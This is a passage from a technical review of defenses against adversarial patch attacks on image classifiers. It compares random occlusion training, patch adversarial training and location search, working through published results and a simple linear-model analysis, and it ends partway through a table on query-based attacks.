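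Standard patch adversarial training was only four points better than random occlusion, which alone would be little reason to use it instead. Meta adversarial training, which stores a collection of 1,000 patches, produced a much larger gain. Random occlusion therefore falls far short of the best patch adversarial training, but not always far short of a basic version.

Rao and colleagues had more success with patch adversarial training against universal patches. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 74.8% for the ordinary model to 9.1% for the one trained with full location search. Their patches covered less of the image, and they trained with 25 iterations per attack instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

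The strength of the attacks used in testing may explain another part. Metzen and colleagues also trained a model against a single universal patch, which they updated along with the model's weights. The model's accuracy was 41% when attacks started from random values, but 9% across all the attacks. For some other patch-trained models, only a few combinations of step size and momentum produced an effective patch from a random start. Metzen and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated robustness because they used one starting method and one set of attack parameters.

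That concern also applies to Rao and colleagues' image-specific tests, which always started the patch from random values. A more varied attack could push the patch-trained model's error on CIFAR-10 above 45.1%. It could barely raise the random occlusion model's error, because that model classified only one of 1,000 images correctly under the existing attack.

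## Why does training on random patches miss the optimized ones?

Random occlusion training fails against optimized patches partly because random draws almost never come close to the strongest patch, which does far more damage than a typical random one. The training also prepares a model for missing evidence but not for the false evidence that an optimized patch adds. Finally, the attacker works on the finished model and can still use its gradients to find weak spots.

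### The best patch and the average patch

The gap between average and worst case can be calculated exactly for a very simple model. Suppose a patch affects the decision only through a linear score:

S = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ... + cₙdₙ

Here d₁ to dₙ are the patch's n pixel values, each between 0 and 1. A higher score favors a wrong class. The coefficients c₁ to cₙ all have absolute value a, but some are positive and some are negative.

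1. In a uniformly random patch, each pixel value has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. The values are independent, so their variances add up. The score has a variance of na²/12 and a standard deviation of a√(n/12).
2. The best patch for the attacker has a value of 1 wherever the coefficient is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Each value then differs from its average by 1/2 in the harmful direction, so the score is na/2 above its average.
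3. Dividing the second result by the first gives (na/2) / (a√(n/12)) = √(3n).

An 8×8 color patch has 192 values, so the best patch shifts the score by √(3 × 192) = 24 standard deviations. The 50×50 patches used by Pintor and colleagues have 7,500 values, which gives 150 standard deviations. The gap grows with patch size because random contributions mostly cancel out, while optimized ones all shift the score in the same direction.

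Training can run out of things to learn from random patches while the model is still vulnerable to optimized ones. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points on an average patch, and random patches change the lead with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average cross-entropy loss is then about 0.01, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. But suppose the most damaging patch lowers the lead by 24 points, to a deficit of 19, for a loss of about 19. Doubling the average lead to 10 would make the average loss negligible and still leave a deficit of 14 on that patch.

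*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made a similar argument about faint changes to a whole image and tested it on handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the images after a fast gradient sign attack. Training with random changes of the same size at every pixel left the error at 86.2%, and training with uniform random changes of up to that size left it at 90.4%. Training on the attack itself lowered the error to 17.9%.

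That last figure is probably too low. Attacks made on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one slightly more often (19.6%) than attacks made on the trained network itself, which suggests that the one-step attack missed the trained network's worst inputs. Even so, random noise clearly fails. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such noise has an expected effect of zero on a linear score and in many cases even lowers the loss. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among the noisy ones.

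### What the linear model leaves out

The factor of 24 is an upper limit, because real coefficients differ in size. If only 48 of the 192 values mattered, and they mattered equally, the factor would be 12. If the coefficients followed a bell curve, it would be about 19.

For a linear classifier with d input values, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change before the prediction flips. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For ImageNet photographs, the random change has to be about 400 times as long. Deep networks are not linear, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied when this result carries over to them in *Robustness of classifiers*.

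An attacker who can choose the worst change, but only within m randomly selected directions, needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. Both results extend to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface at which the prediction changes, is flat enough near the image.

An 8×8 patch on a 32×32 image contains a sixteenth of the input values, so the formula predicts that a perturbation confined to the patch must be √16 = 4 times as long as an unrestricted one. Random noise would have to be √3,072, or about 55, times as long. When Fawzi and colleagues limited the attack to a sixteenth of the directions on a small CIFAR-10 network, the necessary length was on average 1.02 times the prediction. Confining an attack to a small part of the input therefore weakens it fairly little, and much less than choosing the perturbation at random does.

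This comparison is rough, because the pixels of a patch are not a random set of directions. A visible patch also moves the image much further than the faint changes in these experiments, and the decision boundary may curve more at that distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already described the difference between random and adversarial robustness for simpler classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise, which changes only some pixels and so is closer to a random patch.

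The length of real attacks is further evidence of nonlinearity. With steps of 0.05, every pixel value can reach the end of its range within 20 steps, after which a linear model's score could not rise. But the random occlusion model of Rao and colleagues kept making more errors as the number of attack steps increased to 1,000. The linear calculation explains why a large gap is likely, but it can't predict its size for a particular network.

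### How often do random draws hit a failure?

Rao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, which allows at most 10 million random patches. If a random patch makes the model fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is 10 million × p, and the chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−10,000,000p).

The last column of the table relates these probabilities to the linear model. It shows the lead the correct class needs for random patches to cause errors that rarely, as a share of the lead it needs to withstand the best 8×8 patch.

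| Chance that a random patch causes an error | Expected errors in 10 million draws | Chance of at least one | Lead, as a share of what the best patch can overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% | 25% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 29% |

*Calculated for a linear score with 192 equal-sized coefficients, using a normal approximation.*

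Once the correct class's lead reaches a quarter of what is needed to withstand the best patch, there is only a 1% chance that any random patch in the whole training run will cause an error. The model can still fail against any patch more than a quarter as effective as the best one.

The figure of ten million also overstates the coverage, because many patches fool the model on only one image, and each image appears only 200 times. If one in 1,000 random patches causes a failure on a particular image, training has an 18% chance of showing the model such a patch on that image. An 8×8 patch that avoids the central 10×10 pixels can also lie in 336 places, so on average each image gets fewer than one random patch per place.

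In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove an upper bound on the probability that random noise moves an image across a flat decision boundary. If the image has n values and is at distance ε from the boundary, and the noise is drawn from a ball of radius δ around the image, this probability is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

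For a patch with 192 values, the failure rate is at most about 1 in 2 trillion when the noise reaches twice as far as the boundary. When the noise reaches five times as far, the limit rises to 1%, or about 100,000 failures in 10 million draws. Failures are therefore not guaranteed to be rare for a small patch if the boundary is very close. For a patch with 7,500 values, the limit at five times the distance is still far below one in a trillion trillion.

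Sutton and colleagues also tested random noise on real networks. In networks trained to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they found images whose classification a small adversarial change could flip. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each image, up to five times as large as the adversarial one. For a typical pair of classes, only 2.6% of the images flipped under any of them. At ten times the size, 41% did. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, random changes ten times as large flipped only 2.5% of the images.

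Training with random noise did not reliably help. For airplanes and automobiles, uniform noise of up to 0.5 per pixel value lowered the share of correctly classified test images that could be attacked from 87% to 74%, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.5%. For cats and deer, the share that could be attacked rose from 93% to 99%. The noise covered the whole image, which may explain the loss of accuracy. The random patches used by Rao and colleagues caused no such loss.

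The effect of patch training depends on which patches the model sees and whether what it learns from random patches carries over to optimized ones. The rarity of optimized patches among random ones doesn't fully explain why random training misses them. Models correctly classify most test images without having seen them in training, so a model could in principle learn from random patches to ignore optimized ones too. Patch adversarial training doesn't work by showing the model more patches, either. Rao and colleagues attacked only half of each batch, for a total of 5 million patched images.

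### Are random and adversarial robustness linked?

Robustness gained from training on random patches should arguably carry over to optimized ones to some extent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause.

Their argument also starts from a flat decision boundary. Suppose a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value. The boundary must then be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, or about 0.23. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The 1% error rate therefore implies that an adversarial example exists more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

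Real networks came close to this prediction. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that produced a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to that of a linear model.

For a given error rate under noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy image can be from the nearest error. The limit holds for boundaries of any shape. Increasing that distance beyond the limit requires reducing errors under random noise. In experiments, adversarial training did reduce such errors, and training on Gaussian noise moderately improved adversarial robustness.

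The table above suggests how these results can be consistent with the near-total failure of random occlusion. Lowering the error rate on random patches from one in 100 to one in a billion raises the correct class's lead only from 10% to 25% of what the best patch can overcome. That increase may help noticeably against a faint attack, which changes the image only slightly, but it does little against a patch whose pixels can take any value.

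Even the first part of that improvement is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on images with added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but it misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images, which is far more than one in a billion.

The link also has exceptions. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits was more resistant to small perturbations but not to noise, and they attribute this to the model's strongly nonlinear behavior. Their theory concerns Gaussian noise over the whole image, so applying it to patches is an extrapolation.

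### Missing evidence and false evidence

Random patches may also fail to prepare a model for optimized ones because they only hide evidence for the correct class, while optimized patches also add evidence for a wrong one. For example, a classifier might add up evidence from 16 equal regions, each of which contributes one point to "stop sign". Covering one region with a blank square lowers the total from 16 to 15. An optimized patch of the same size that contributes 20 points to "speed limit" changes the decision, because 20 is more than the 15 points left for "stop sign".

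Training on blank squares teaches the model to classify images correctly when any one region is hidden, but it doesn't limit how much a single region can add to the wrong class's score. Filling the squares with random pixel values is not much better, because random pixels rarely look like evidence for any class.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) compared these effects in *PatchAttack*. Their attack has access only to the model's output scores and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide where to put patches on ImageNet photographs. One version chooses the size and position of up to three gray rectangles. The gray is the dataset's average color, as in Cutout, so this version amounts to Cutout with the placement chosen by an attacker.

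The gray rectangles were effective when the attack could produce any wrong class. Missing evidence can therefore cause errors, and random occlusion training addresses this weakness. The rectangles did poorly when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class. Yang and colleagues explain that single-color patches can remove information but can't add any. Letting the attack choose the rectangles' color helped somewhat.

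For another version of the attack, Yang and colleagues built a dictionary of 30 texture images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and cut patches from the textures of the target class. This version succeeded more than 99% of the time on several types of network. On average, the patches covered about 3% of the image when any error counted as success and about 10% when the network had to output a particular class.

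Yang and colleagues did not optimize these patches pixel by pixel, so the result does not depend on finding one exact pattern among trillions. A piece of texture that resembles another class is enough. This supports the distinction between missing and false evidence without relying on the rarity of optimized patches. However, they did not retrain the models with random occlusion, so the experiment does not measure how much each cause contributes to the defense's failure.

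### Vision transformers

One model can resist random damage better than another but be more vulnerable to optimized patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) showed this in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by comparing residual networks (ResNets) with vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and process them as a sequence.

Gu and colleagues trained two DeiT transformers and two ResNets of similar size with the same settings, and the models in each pair had similar accuracy on clean images. They divided each 224×224 ImageNet photograph into 196 tiles. In one test, they damaged randomly chosen tiles with noise, blur and other natural corruptions at the highest severity. In the other, they optimized the contents of one or more tiles for 10,000 iterations.

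| Model | 32 tiles damaged | 96 tiles damaged | All 196 damaged | 1 tile optimized | 2 tiles optimized | 4 tiles optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

*Share of previously correct images that each model misclassified, from Gu and colleagues.*

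DeiT-small made less than half as many errors as ResNet-50 when 96 tiles were damaged, but twice as many when a single tile was optimized. A developer who chose between them by testing random damage would pick the model that is easier to attack.

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tiles. Attention computes a weighted average of the tiles, with weights that sum to one. A tile's weight depends exponentially on a relevance score that the network computes. If all 196 tiles have equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one tile's score by 8 increases its weight to 94% and leaves 6% for the other 195 tiles.

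A naturally damaged tile tends to get a low weight, so the transformer largely ignores it. But an attacker can optimize a tile to get a high weight, and the same mechanism then suppresses the real evidence.

Several checks support this explanation. Gu and colleagues divided the relevance scores by a constant slightly above 1, which evens out the weights. In the example above, a constant of 1.3 would reduce the dominant tile's weight from 94% to 71%. The change made the transformers more robust to optimized tiles with little loss of clean accuracy. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to small neighborhoods, were about as robust as convolutional networks such as ResNets. MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into tiles but has no attention, was about as robust too. One optimized tile fooled it 31.4% of the time.

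Part of the transformers' weakness depends on the attacker lining up the patch with the tiles. When Gu and colleagues placed an optimized patch of the same size at a random position, DeiT-small's error fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than ResNet-50's. The study compares network designs, not training methods, so it is indirect evidence about random occlusion, but it does show that a network can become good at ignoring damaged regions but not optimized ones.

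### The attacker moves last

The attacker optimizes a patch for the final weights after random occlusion training is over. This order would matter even if the training patches were harmful.

Suppose a developer finds the best patch for the linear model, then changes the model so that half of the coefficients switch sign. The old patch now helps the attacker at half of its pixels and hurts at the other half, so its total effect is zero. But the attacker can reset each pixel to suit the new coefficients, and the new best patch is again 24 standard deviations from the average.

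An attacker who has the gradients can find the new patch with very little work. A patch of 192 values, each 0 or 1, has 2¹⁹² possible settings, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is far too many to try. But for a linear score, a single gradient gives the sign of every coefficient and therefore the whole patch. A deep network takes more steps because its gradient changes as the patch changes.

Random occlusion does not make the gradients that guide the attack less useful. The error rate of Rao and colleagues' random occlusion model rose steadily as the attack ran longer, as expected if each gradient step still led toward a more harmful patch. Some other defenses have looked robust only because their gradients became too small to guide an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several of these, including image compression and color depth reduction. The defenses did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise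 either, so making the gradients useless would only hide the failures.

Patch adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker by optimizing patches against it during training, as the attacker would. If an update only moves the model's weak spot, the next training patch will be optimized against the new one. This training is only as good as the attack it uses, so a model trained against 25-step attacks can still fail against 1,000-step ones.

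## Which must be optimized, the patch's position or its contents?

To be well protected, a model needs to train on patches with optimized contents, placed at many different positions. Searching for the most harmful position can add protection, but random positions sometimes work better for the same amount of computation.

Random occlusion training uses random contents at random positions, while patch adversarial training with full location search optimizes both. Rao and colleagues also trained three models between these extremes, all on patches with optimized contents. The first was trained with the patch always near the top left corner of the image. The second was trained with the patch at a random position, which stayed fixed while the attack optimized the patch's pixels. The third used partial location search, which tries one random move per step, while full search tries four.

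### Optimized patches at a single position

The next table compares some of these models under two attacks that both optimize the patch's contents. One attack keeps the patch at the same fixed position near the corner, and the other places it at random positions.

| Training patches | Signs, fixed position | Signs, random positions | CIFAR-10, fixed position | CIFAR-10, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
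| None | 12.5% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random contents, random positions | 6.7% | 69.2% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Optimized contents, fixed position | 3.0% | 85.6% | 63.4% | 82.1% |
| Optimized contents, random positions | 3.4% | 11.3% | 51.0% | 60.9% |

*Robust test error, from Rao and colleagues.*

On traffic signs, training on optimized patches at one position led to 85.6% error against randomly placed patches, compared with 69.2% for training with random occlusion. Rao and colleagues take this as a hint that a patch's position may matter more than its contents.

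Varying the patch's position matters more on traffic signs and optimizing its contents matters more on CIFAR-10, but giving up either one raises the error substantially on both datasets. Compared with training on optimized patches at random positions, fixing the position raises the error by 74 percentage points on traffic signs and 21 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the random positions but using random contents raises it by 58 points on traffic signs and 39 on CIFAR-10.

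On traffic signs, patches at the fixed position were fairly harmless. The ordinary model's error under attack there was only 12.5%, probably because the corner of a sign photograph is mostly background. The attacks used in training would therefore rarely have found a serious weakness to correct. On CIFAR-10, patches at the same position fooled the ordinary model on almost every image, and training there partly carried over to other positions.

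Even so, on CIFAR-10, training with the patch at a fixed position gave less protection at that position than training at random positions, with errors of 63.4% and 51.0%. Under a weaker attack, with 50 iterations and three restarts, the two models were about equal (12.7% and 13.2%). A model trained with the patch always in the same place may learn to resist the particular patterns that short attacks find there, but not the others that longer attacks find.

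*IPG* (2025) proposes a way to generate more varied training patches. It similarly warns that patch attacks tend to use specific positions and shapes, so a model is more likely to withstand only the patches it saw in training.

### Random or searched positions

The patch's position has to vary, so it must be either drawn at random or chosen by searching for a harmful one. Searching takes extra forward passes, so Rao and colleagues compared the methods twice. In the main experiment, every training attack took 25 gradient steps, regardless of how many forward passes the search added. In the other, every attack had 50 forward passes, enough for 50 gradient steps without location search, 25 with partial search or 10 with full search.

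| Position of training patches | CIFAR-10, 25 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | Signs, 25 steps | Signs, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 85.1% | 76.9% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 35.7% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
| Partial search | 62.8% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Full search | 45.1% | 56.5% | 10.6% | 23.2% |

*Robust test error against the attack with full location search, from Rao and colleagues. Partial search uses 25 steps in both experiments, so its results are the same.*

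With 25 steps each, random positions gave 67% of the benefit of full search on CIFAR-10 and 93% on traffic signs. Full search lowered the error on CIFAR-10 by 18 points, but only under a strong attack. Under a weaker attack with 50 iterations and three restarts, the random, partial-search and full-search models all had errors between 24% and 26%.

On CIFAR-10, extra computation helped more when used to optimize the patch's contents than its position. With equal computation, random positions did best. Raising the number of gradient steps from 25 to 50 lowered the error from 63.3% to 35.7%, well below the 45.1% of the full-search model in the main experiment.

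On traffic signs, partial search did best for the same amount of computation, with half the error of random positions. When the steps at random positions were doubled, the error rose from 16.4% to 20.0%. Rao and colleagues report only one model per method, so part of that increase may be variation between training runs.

The equal-compute experiment is not quite even, because it counts only forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a training attack with random positions takes as long as 150 forward passes, compared with 100 for partial search and 70 for full search. The extra computation favors random positions, but it probably doesn't explain their success on CIFAR-10. Full search with 25 steps takes as long as 175 forward passes and still had a higher error than random positions with 50 steps. On traffic signs, partial search won despite using less computation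 than random positions.

Rao and colleagues did not train a full-search model with 50 steps, so it is unclear whether the benefits of more steps and a better position would be additive.

### Why the search adds less than the contents

An attacker who can optimize the patch's contents has little need to search for a position if nearly every position works. Rao and colleagues mapped where patches ended up after 1,000 restarts of a ten-step attack with full location search. Against the ordinary model and the random occlusion model, patches could succeed almost anywhere outside the protected center. Against the patch-trained models, patches had to move to specific places to succeed, and none of the 1,000 attempts succeeded against the full-search model. A ten-step attack is weak, so the places where it failed are not necessarily safe.

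Adding full location search to the attack raised the random occlusion model's error on CIFAR-10 only from 99.7% to 99.9%, since the error was already close to 100%. On traffic signs, where some positions were much safer than others, it raised the error from 69.2% to 79.9%.

Position matters more when the patch is small. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* describes an attack that trains a second network to output a patch's contents and position for each image. On an undefended face-recognition model, patches covering 2% of the image succeeded 76.4% of the time at learned positions and 58.8% at random ones. For patches covering 10%, the rates were 99.5% and 96.5%.

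*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that patches at random positions were nearly as effective as patches placed where the model was most sensitive to the image, which gives even less reason to search for a position. Effectiveness depended more on whether the attacker placed the patch by the same rule when optimizing it and when using it.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

The best-known method that searches for a position is Wu and colleagues' rectangular occlusion attack, which first finds the position with a gray rectangle and then optimizes the pixels inside it. The exhaustive version moves the rectangle five pixels at a time on 224×224 faces and two at a time on 32×32 traffic signs, so it tests a 7×7 rectangle at 169 of the 676 possible positions on a sign.

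The faster version shortlists positions by computing the gradient for the original image once and summing the squared gradient values inside each possible rectangle. It then tests only the positions with the largest totals, 10 for signs and 30 for faces.

Wu and colleagues trained models on these rectangles and tested them against attacks of other shapes. One of these, the stop-sign attack, optimizes a set of small stickers at fixed places on the sign. After 1,000 iterations, an ordinary model classified 25% of the attacked signs correctly, compared with 90.5% for the model trained with the exhaustive search and 84% for the one trained with the faster search. Clean accuracy on all 16 types of sign fell from 98.7% to 92.5% with the exhaustive search and to 95.8% with the faster one.

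On faces, they used universal patches that aimed for one particular wrong identity and lay at random positions.

| Share of the image covered | Ordinary training | Exhaustive search | Faster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean images) | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 63.2% | 92.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 44.1% | 31.3% |

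*Accuracy on face recognition after training with 70×70 rectangles, from Wu and colleagues.*

The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image, and the protection extended to patches one and a half times as large. For larger patches, protection depended heavily on the training settings.

These results are strong, but they don't show how much optimizing the patch's position and optimizing its contents each contribute. Wu and colleagues did not train a model with random occlusion, with the worst-placed gray rectangle alone, or with optimized contents at random positions.

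The stop-sign experiments compared training with an exhaustive position search and a faster one, using two rectangle shapes and four numbers of gradient steps. Against the 1,000-iteration attack, the exhaustive search did better in five of the eight pairs and averaged 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the faster search. A more thorough search therefore made no consistent difference. More gradient steps didn't reliably help either. Average accuracy rose from 78% with seven steps to 85% with 30, then fell to 81% with 50. The test set had only 40 stop signs, so one sign is worth 2.5 points and small differences mean little.

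*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* criticizes choosing the position with a gray rectangle before optimizing the patch, because the worst position for the rectangle may not be the worst one for the patch. This is plausible, because a gray rectangle only hides part of the image, so testing it can't show where misleading content would cause the most errors.

Training on patches whose contents and position come from the same network gave higher accuracy than the method of Wu and colleagues. Accuracy was 94.9% compared with 85.9% under the eyeglasses attack, 94.6% compared with 90.8% on attacked stop signs, and 53.2% compared with 50.6% on ImageNet with patches covering 5% of the image.

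Other differences in training could also explain these gains, besides choosing the position and contents together. The joint method trained for 1,000 epochs on faces, while Wu and colleagues trained for five in their original experiments. The joint method also replaced the gradient steps with a network that produces each patch in a single pass.

### Optimizing the position alone

An obvious compromise would be to train only on the worst-placed blank rectangles, which requires forward passes to find the position but no gradient steps to fill the patch. No published experiment seems to have trained a model this way and then attacked it directly with optimized patches. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained models on badly placed blank masks but evaluated them only as part of a defense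 that masks images at test time.

The closest experiment used stickers instead of blank rectangles. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who put an ordinary sticker, such as a cartoon picture, on a face and choose only its position and angle. Effective positions clustered in a few regions of the face, so a randomly placed sticker would often miss them. For training, the researchers used a second network to predict the harmful regions for each face and drew positions from those regions.

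They tested two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, against four attacks that searched for the sticker's position. On FaceNet, the most effective attack succeeded 84.3% of the time after ordinary training, 59.4% after training with patches at random positions and 6.0% after training with searched positions. On ArcFace, the figures were 53.2%, 12.8% and 7.8%. Searching for the position during training helps when the attacker can't change the sticker's contents.

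Training on patches with both optimized contents and searched positions did slightly worse in this test, at 15.4% on FaceNet and 18.8% on ArcFace. That is unsurprising, because all the attacks used stickers with fixed patterns. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether position-only training would withstand an adversarial patch with optimized contents.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that covers every possible patch content at once and varies only how it chooses positions. The method lets each pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of outputs that could result. For example, if part of a network computes 2a − 3b, and a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1, its output must lie between −3 and 2. Passing such ranges through the whole network gives a limit on the damage any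 patch at a given position can do, and training improves the worst limit among the positions tested.

| Positions tested per training image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 hours |
| 5 random | 39.0% | 14.6% | 0.7 hours |
| 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 hours |
| 10 chosen by a second network | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 hours |
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 hours |

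*CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, from Chiang and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images proved to be classified correctly whatever the patch contains and wherever it lies.*

Testing ten random patch positions gave 85% of the certified accuracy of testing all 784, in less than 2% of the time. Choosing the ten positions with a second network added only 0.2 percentage points and made training take more than four times as long. On handwritten digits, the same change raised certified accuracy from 49.6% to 53.1%, so choosing positions this way can help somewhat more on other data.

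The time saved can also go toward a larger network. Chiang and colleagues trained one on only a few positions per image, and it reached 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 15.4 hours. They estimated that training it on all positions would take almost 15 days.

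## Does random occlusion help against attackers who cannot see the model?

Random occlusion training probably gives little protection against an attacker who cannot see the model's weights but can query it thousands of times. It may help more against patches transferred from another model, which are much weaker, but no published experiment seems to isolate its effect on them.

### Patches transferred from other models

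The largest test of transferred patches is ImageNet-Patch. Pintor and colleagues optimized ten 50×50 patches on three fairly small networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Each patch covers 5% of a 224×224 image and is meant to make a model predict a different class, such as "banana" or "sock". They rotated and shifted each patch during optimization so that it would work in many positions. They then pasted each patch onto the same 5,000 test images at random positions and angles, and tested 127 models on the patched images.

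They report individual figures for 15 models, including these nine, none of which they used to optimize the patches:

| Model or training method | Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patches | Images assigned to the patch's target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | Standard | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | Standard | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
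| Anti-aliasing | Augmentation | 56.6% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| DeepAugment | Augmentation | 76.9% | 63.2% | 2.0% |
| Rotated images | Augmentation | 68.4% | 49.5% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training, first model | Adversarial | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training, second model | Adversarial | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training, third model | Adversarial | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |

*From Pintor and colleagues.*

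The patches lowered average accuracy from 71.0% to 47.4% for standard models, from 67.3% to 43.9% for models trained with data augmentation, and from 60.0% to 45.5% for adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained models lost the least accuracy, although they were trained on faint changes to the whole image rather than on patches. Pintor and colleagues conclude that data augmentation does not generally improve robustness to adversarial patches.

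### Which augmentations did the benchmark include?

That conclusion provides little evidence about random occlusion, because none of the three models in the augmentation group was trained with Cutout or Random Erasing. One of them used anti-aliasing instead of augmentation. Anti-aliasing changes the network itself by slightly blurring its internal feature maps before shrinking them.

The anti-aliased model also lowers the group's average, probably for an unrelated reason. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as AlexNet's (56.2%), so it is very likely a modified AlexNet, and AlexNet is one of the three networks used to optimize the patches. The other two models' average accuracy falls from about 73% to 56%, a smaller loss than in the standard group. But the models differ in architecture as well as training, so the smaller loss doesn't show that augmentation helped either.

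The wider pool of 127 models probably includes some trained with random occlusion. Pintor and colleagues took their models from two public collections. One is the testbed from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which includes a ResNet-50 trained with Cutout and several models trained with CutMix. However, the testbed has 204 models, so Pintor and colleagues must have left some out, and they plot the wider results by group without naming the models.

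The missing comparison, between an ordinary ResNet-50 and the Cutout version, would be easy to make because the patches are public and Taori and colleagues list both models. Testing them would take 50,000 forward passes per model and no new optimization.

### How strong is a transferred patch?

A transferred patch loses most of its ability to produce a particular wrong answer. The patches produced their target class on 26% to 61% of images with the three source networks, but on at most 10.6% with the nine models in the table.

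MobileNet's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points, but it assigned only 1.7% of the images to the target class. The patch still provided some false evidence for the target, which was among MobileNet's five most likely classes 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the classes were ranked at random. Most of the new errors were predictions of other classes, and some may have occurred because the patch hid part of the object. Random occlusion training addresses that weakness, so it could plausibly help more against attackers who cannot see the model than against a patch optimized for it.

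Image-specific patches transfer even less well. Gu and colleagues found that a patch made for one image on one network had hardly any effect on other networks, so a model that withstands such a patch has passed a very easy test. Brown and colleagues made a universal patch work on an unseen model, but it had to be much larger than a white-box patch for a single image. On a third-party recognition app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

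Random patches are an even easier test. Pintor and colleagues also pasted randomly generated patches onto the images and found that a model's accuracy on them was almost a linear function of its clean accuracy, so this test added little information beyond the results on clean images. The relationship was weaker for optimized patches, partly because the adversarially trained models did better than expected from their clean accuracy.

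Printed patches can transfer too. Pintor and colleagues took 90 photographs of a joystick, a sandal and a lemon with the patches on or next to them. The DeepAugment model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 32.2%, and MobileNet's from 78.9% to 34.4%. Because the test used only three objects, it is weak evidence about how the models compare.

### Attackers who query the model

An attacker who can submit images and read the model's confidence scores can optimize a patch for that model directly, without relying on transfer. Sparse-RS, a widely used attack of this kind, repeatedly makes a random change to the patch's position or pixels and keeps the change if it helps the attack. This is slower than optimizing with gradients.

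Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, ran the patch version of Sparse-RS on four ImageNet models and compared it with a simpler attack of their own, which draws thin, plain-colored bars on the image. The bar attack works as follows:

1. Try 25 bars with random positions, angles and colors, and keep the one that leaves the correct class with the lowest probability.
2. Repeat until the bars cover about 2% of the image.
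3. Remove one bar at a time and try 25 replacements, keeping any that lower the probability further.

| Model | One patch, 1% of the image | One patch, 2% | Bars, about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.3% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
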